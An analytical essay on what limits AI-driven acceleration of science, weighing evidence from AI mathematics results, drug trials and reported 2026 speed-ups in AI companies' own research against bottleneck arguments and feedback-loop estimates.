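In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tries to estimate how much AI could speed up progress. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as people and can direct laboratory equipment. He then asks how much extra intelligence would help when other things are scarce, since an air force short of planes gains little from another pilot. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. He expects these to restrict what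 intelligence can do heavily at first and less later, as AI finds ways around all of them except the laws of physics. Amodei's company sells AI, and he calls his forecasts guesses, but his list is useful.

### Experiments that take a fixed time

Some waiting is unavoidable. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. But a more capable system could save time elsewhere in a project. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes three weeks of planning and analysis and three weeks of growing cells:

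| What changes | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | 60 weeks |
| Planning and analysis become instant | 10 | 3 | 30 weeks |
| Better choices also reduce the number of rounds | 4 | 3 | 12 weeks |
| A new method also gives results after a week | 4 | 1 | 4 weeks |

Instant thinking only halves the time. Choosing better experiments saves more time, and so does inventing a quicker way to get the result. How many rounds of experiments a system could skip depends on how much it can predict from what people already know, which varies by problem.

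Amodei is optimistic about what more intelligence could do in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold. One of his examples is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. They had the facts but lacked the idea, the opposite of Kelly's cases. However, such an idea is much easier to spot in hindsight, and somebody still had to test it on living cells.

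Amodei thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. But if the amount of ordinary laboratory work stayed the same, ten times as many tools might make progress only 1.8 times as fast, assuming that tools and laboratory work are equally important and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

### Equipment and factories

Some people expect that AI will first improve through software alone, and that the improved systems will then deal with the physical bottlenecks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases of an "industrial explosion". AI first directs human workers, then robots and automated factories build more of themselves, and finally machines make products with atomic precision. They discuss whether the physical economy could eventually double every week.

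AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates slower growth, using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If machines did all the work, physical output would double about once a year, instead of once every few decades as it does now. A Forethought interview gives the same figure even with heavy regulation, but it uses the same method, so it adds little independent support.

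The tables record how industries depend on one another. For example, they show a steelworks along with the ore, electricity and machinery it buys. The estimate suggests that industries can depend heavily on each other and still grow quickly together, as long as none runs short of workers. Suppose machines worth $100 million can make another $100 million of machines in a year, after the cost of materials. If the owners keep reinvesting, they will have about 1,000 times as many machines after ten years.

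*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) presents a model in which the economy grows fast without technological progress. If an AI system that does one worker's job costs $15,000 to build, and the economy invests a fifth of its output, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year. The model assumes that people can always build more of whatever they need. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that land or energy might run short, but they object that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would still allow. They consider widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century about as likely as not.

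Building more machines doesn't make them better. If the number of factories had doubled every year in the 2000s, chipmakers could have made far more chips of the existing kinds, but ASML's engineers would still have lacked a light source bright enough for EUV lithography. More capable engineers would probably have needed fewer attempts to build one.

The software-first argument also requires software to improve enough to produce systems that are good at physical engineering as well as programming before software progress stalls.

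### Data that nobody has collected

A more intelligent system could learn more from existing data and choose more carefully what to measure next. But it couldn't tell which of two theories was right if both fit all the existing measurements equally well. Amodei thinks particle physicists are in this position, and that a more intelligent system might help them mainly by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

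In some systems, even good data don't allow a long forecast. Small errors in measuring a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, grow exponentially. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Engineers can sometimes design something that doesn't depend on the forecast.

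### Approval, trust and adoption

A new drug or machine also needs permission, customers and people who know how to use it. For reasons like these, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI to electricity in factories, where owners had to reorganise the work to get the full benefit. He cites figures that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, raising labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

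Those figures, from the early years of generative AI, imply that each hour of work done with it was about 25 per cent more productive. Even if AI had done all of that work instantly, overall productivity would have risen by less than 4 per cent. To gain much more, people would have to use AI for more of their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this holds even if AI learns to improve itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. But limits that should exist may not last. One argument in the Forethought interview is that competition makes restraint unstable, since anyone who holds back risks falling behind. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting global cooperation.

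A more capable system could prepare applications in an afternoon, design better trials and find cheaper ways to show that a product is safe. It couldn't make regulators or patients trust the results, although a good record would help.

AI companies can use their own systems for research before anyone else adopts them. Slow adoption is therefore a better argument against rapid change in the wider economy than against rapid progress in AI. Slow adoption could still delay AI progress if systems have to learn some skills by working in the world. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on *AI as Normal Technology*, raises the possibility that nobody can develop human-level AI in isolation from the real world.

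### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, so they avoid most physical delays. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, which an unreleased model had produced. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

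That is roughly one published group of results for every 11 problems. The failures hardly matter when an attempt takes hours, but the same 4,000 attempts would have kept 100 laboratories busy for ten years if each had been a three-month experiment.

About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's advisory group had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported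 that the group hadn't endorsed them.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on.

Checking a proof in Lean shows that its conclusion follows, but people still have to make sure it is the conclusion they wanted. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code and the written paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution.

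In October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes.

The most thoroughly checked result came from another company, Anthropic. On 20 November, its mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within about a day, using several independent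 checking programs.

According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof yet. Some of OpenAI's papers have the same problem. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

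So human understanding has become a slow step in mathematics. It needn't slow AI systems as much, because they can build on a checked theorem before anyone understands why it is true. But they still rely on knowledge from people. Alpöge's proof, for example, builds on Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which many people spent years writing.

### Four years of work on an enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

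If the group is right, Claude didn't replace those four years of research. It may still have noticed something in the findings that people had missed, as biologists missed the use of CRISPR for 25 years. A fair test would be to give the same findings to other scientists, and to give Claude only what the group had already published. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much time Claude saved.

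Mathematicians have had a similar dispute. According to Information Age, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Navier-Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. So unpublished human work could have contributed even though no laboratory was involved.

### What remains after predicting a protein's shape

Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 can often predict it in minutes or hours, which removes a slow step from some drug research. Kelly quotes a forecast in which a superhuman AI solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins within hours, orders some proteins from laboratories and has a working nanomachine about two days later. AlphaFold achieved much of the first step for natural proteins, and no nanomachine followed. But AlphaFold only predicts structures,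 so it couldn't have planned the other steps.

Researchers still have to find out whether a protein matters in a disease, and whether a drug aimed at it is safe and effective. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) reports early results in which 80 to 90 per cent of drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That was better than the industry's usual rate. About 40 per cent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work in patients, and that was close to the usual rate.

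The count included very few second-phase trials, and the companies had used many kinds of AI besides structure prediction. The results fit the hypothesis that AI had made it easier to design safe molecules but not to choose the right target in the body. There were too few trials to establish this, and companies may since have become better at choosing targets.

Choosing better drugs to test would reduce the number of trials more than the length of each one. At a success rate of 40 per cent, companies need about 25 second-phase trials to get ten drugs through. At 80 per cent they would need 12 or 13, but patients in each trial would still have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it works. To shorten the trials, researchers would need earlier signs of success that regulators would accept, which a better understanding of the disease might provide.

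Amodei expects much faster progress because he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would choose targets, invent methods and direct experiments, as well as analyse data. AlphaFold is not such a system, and these trials did not test one.

### What three cases can show

AI has replaced much of the search for proofs and some of the laboratory work on protein shapes. In both fields, people had already built up a lot of reliable knowledge and had a clear way to check answers. The trial data don't show AI replacing tests on patients, and the enzyme case doesn't show that AI can work without laboratory findings.

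These cases count against the most sweeping claims on both sides. Thinking alone can produce discoveries, at least in mathematics, and a breakthrough in one step of drug research doesn't make the remaining steps fast. But three cases can't show how much faster science as a whole could become. They are also a biased sample, because AI's successes get more attention than the fields in which it achieved nothing.

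The comparison also fails to separate the effect of the field from the effect of the AI system. AlphaFold 2 is a specialised program from 2020, while the mathematical results came from some of the most capable models of 2026. Biology may look slower partly because biologists don't yet have a system as good as the ones mathematicians have. Forecasters have underestimated AI in mathematics before. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) points out that a group of forecasters with an excellent record gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July of that year.

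Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics, but thinks their arguments show at most that AI will transform the world more slowly and less completely than its keenest supporters expect. The three cases fit that view. They also suggest that the effect on AI research will depend on how much of that research resembles mathematics. Testing code resembles mathematics, but a training run that takes months is more like a slow experiment in biology.

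## What has happened where AI already does much of AI research?

AI companies already use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. We can therefore check whether this has made AI improve faster, or whether slow experiments and the tasks left to people have offset most of the gain.

### Two predictions

Suppose half the time in a research project goes on coding, and half on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If AI speeds up only the coding, the other half limits the gain, like the slow steps in Thorstad's example of an algorithm. How much it limits the gain depends on the share of the work that AI speeds up:

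| Share of the work that AI makes eight times as fast | Overall speed | Overall speed if that work became instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 2.9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 4.7 times | 10 times |

If bottlenecks limit progress, research stays near the top of this table, and AI keeps improving at the tasks it already does while overall progress hardly changes. If AI can work around the bottlenecks, research moves down the table and progress keeps speeding up. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan similarly distinguished between automating research tasks and making progress faster.

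Both views allow for a modest speed-up at first, so we can't tell which is right from one measurement of the pace. Rapid self-improvement would require the pace to keep rising as AI takes on more kinds of work.

### Gains on single tasks

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and concern its own model, Claude. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains an AI model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

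A gain that large suggests the original code left a lot of room for improvement. Companies' code for their biggest training runs probably leaves much less, because engineers have spent years on it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half the chip's full efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. They also note that AI systems generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging.

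Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its programs in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's developers produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, The Decoder reports. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It surveyed 130 employees in March, and their median estimate was that Claude made them four times as productive. The company thinks the real figure is a bit lower.

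There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the framing of the questions was a problem, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Ramez Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

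Claude has also improved at deciding what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This gain is much smaller than the one on training code, but it concerns judgement, which many sceptics expect will still come from people.

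### Longer tasks and open questions

OpenAI's models look less impressive in the company's records of its own research. According to Naam, they completed 86 per cent of tasks without help when the tasks would take a person under 15 minutes. They could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80 per cent of the time, and that length was no greater in July than its average since January. On METR's coding tests, Mythos Preview could complete three-hour tasks with the same reliability.

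Naam estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do tasks of about four hours on METR's tests, 16 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models could reliably do in the company's own research. He concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. But he acknowledges that the tasks are different, and there are other reasons for caution. Researchers may step in to save time when a model would have succeeded anyway. They may also give better models harder tasks of the same length, so the models could improve without their success rate rising.

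In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could answer a research question from beginning to end. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

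Since the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. Automating all of the engineering still didn't produce acceptable research, as the bottleneck view predicts. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and people who have already answered a question in one way may judge a different approach harshly. The agents' work could also have been useful to a researcher who knew which parts to keep.

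Many AI researchers expected this division between engineering and judgement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. One PhD student said that most ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which.

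Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

It is hard to say which group to trust. People at the companies see results that nobody else does, but some participants pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics told the interviewers that their own culture rewards scepticism. The sample also wasn't random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are better evidence of which bottlenecks researchers take seriously than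 of how many researchers expect an explosion.

### From more code to faster progress

Outside the AI companies, AI has increased coding much more than it has increased the output of finished software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

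These figures fit the top half of the table. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30 per cent, coding had made up about 36 per cent of the work behind each release. Making coding instant would have raised releases by only 56 per cent. The calculation is rough because developers may also have put more into each release.

Until recently, AI progress seemed to show the same pattern. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This was only slightly faster than the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch had measured since 2024, even though AI was writing far more of the code.

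Anthropic has set a threshold for taking stronger security measures, which is AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. It invited METR to check.

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their report on 5 November. They used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that overall, progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast, but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. NDTV's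 *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

The report included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without models like these, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Epoch's index covers public models, which helps to explain why it shows so little change. Many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed a year earlier had expected companies to keep their most useful research models to themselves.

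Estimates of the speed-up have risen within a few weeks, from at least 1.5 times in the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 from METR. This could mean the pace is still increasing, but the estimates share most of their data, and the interval around METR's estimate includes the other two.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is a large effect for a system that researchers still use mainly as an assistant. METR's earlier review criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

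Even so, a speed-up of 1.7 times doesn't show that AI has overcome the bottlenecks. If it came entirely from writing code eight times as fast, coding would have made up 48 per cent of the research time, and making coding instant would raise the speed-up only to 1.9 times. If progress became three or four times as fast, AI would almost certainly have to be speeding up other parts of the research too.

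The gap between employees' reported productivity and the company's progress also fits the table. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues had suggested watching for a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity. The employees' estimate already exceeds that, but the pace of progress has only doubled.

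### Other explanations for the speed-up

Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that Mythos was a single data point. He thought an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it, and that the company might not be able to keep increasing compute so fast. METR can now draw on several later models, and says it is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. According to Rodriguez, METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long.

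That leaves the computing power that companies use for experiments and for running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues report that at OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If Anthropic did something similar, some of its speed-up came from giving its AI agents more chips rather than from making the agents better. Such a gain can't be repeated for long, because the share can't go above 100 per cent.

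If experiments didn't get more computing power than usual, METR's result is evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. In that version, AI labour can't substitute for experiments at all (an elasticity of substitution of zero), just as extra left shoes can't substitute for right ones. Extra AI labour then could not have sped up research that was already limited by a shortage of experiments. But the company's supply of chips was growing throughout, so the result doesn't show whether a software intelligence explosion could happen with a fixed supply.

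METR acknowledges that progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, might also have been slower than normal, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Progress has sped up before, at a time when AI could have contributed little to research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and that change began ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent. METR argues that this time is different, but its argument depends on evidence that outsiders can't see.

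Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

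The missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the investigation and that METR isn't confident in this conclusion. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes how many forecasters now expect powerful AI sooner because of the report. Their agreement adds little evidence, since they are mostly reacting to the same partly hidden material.

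The index may exaggerate the change because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI would be most useful for improving those abilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". In their example, an AI system needs two processes and AI can make only one cheaper, so the gains run out until somebody improves the other. A year of doubled progress could be such a spurt or the start of a longer period of faster progress.

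AI progress can also accelerate despite diminishing returns. In an analysis summarised on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up while each unit of progress had become more expensive. If a company triples its spending in a year and each point on the index costs 50 per cent more, it gains points twice as fast. Its progress would slow if its spending stopped growing while points kept getting more expensive.

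Garicano and Imas also conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. From past data, they estimate that AI software improves about as fast as research effort grows, with both roughly tripling every year. They also estimate that making software 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on Epoch's index by 6.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research at least 2.7 times as productive, a gain of roughly 15 per cent for every point.

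They then compared this with what AI users report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, or 60 per cent of the gain required for the loop. The total gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

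Anthropic's staff now report a gain of about 12 times, but the newer models they use presumably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the required gain is also larger. The more recent change is harder to dismiss, because a real doubling of their productivity between Mythos 5 and the newest model would meet the threshold if the newest model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also point out that helping people work faster raises total research effort by less than it raises their productivity, because research also needs chips.

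Naam is more pessimistic. He wrote in September that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because improving AI faces diminishing returns at every step. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar figure if only its estimate of AI's effect on productivity is changed. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is only about 2 to 4 per cent per point, so the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from uncertainty about how much AI helps people now.

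A loop too weak to sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress. Let G be the loop's strength, where 1 is the threshold for sustaining itself. If more chips or people improve AI by 1 per cent, the better AI eventually produces a further improvement of G per cent, which produces another of G² per cent, and so on. When G is below 1, these improvements total 1/(1 − G) per cent. If the supply of chips and people keeps growing as before, progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − G) times as fast as it would be without the loop.

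| Strength of the loop (G) | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating |

If Naam defines the threshold in the same way, his estimate implies a G between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9 per cent implies a G of about 0.6. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration in METR's report, the report's central figure implies a G of about 0.4, and its full range implies a G of about 0.2 to 0.6. The three estimates overlap, although people cite them on opposite sides of the debate.

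This calculation is rough. It assumes that the loop's effects have had time to build up, but METR measured a single year, so G could be higher than 0.4. It could also be lower, if METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration or the index exaggerates the progress. The table shows why small errors in G matter more as the loop gets stronger. Raising G from 0.1 to 0.2 makes little difference to the pace of progress, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the pace.

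Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. In fields where a computer can check the answers, he says, AI has repeatedly gone from worse than most people to better than the best. Once that happens in AI research, each automated researcher could work around the clock at ten times human speed, doing about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. On this view, OpenAI's 15-minute tasks are no better evidence against such a jump than AI's poor arithmetic was in 2023, though we would also see those tasks if the jump never came.

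Doing 50 times as much work doesn't necessarily produce 50 times as much progress. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looks at experiments in which many agents work on the same problem. He finds that extra agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether, though he acknowledges that there are few such experiments. If the pattern holds for AI research, millions of copies of an AI could finish the routine work almost immediately but still be held up by problems that require a new idea.
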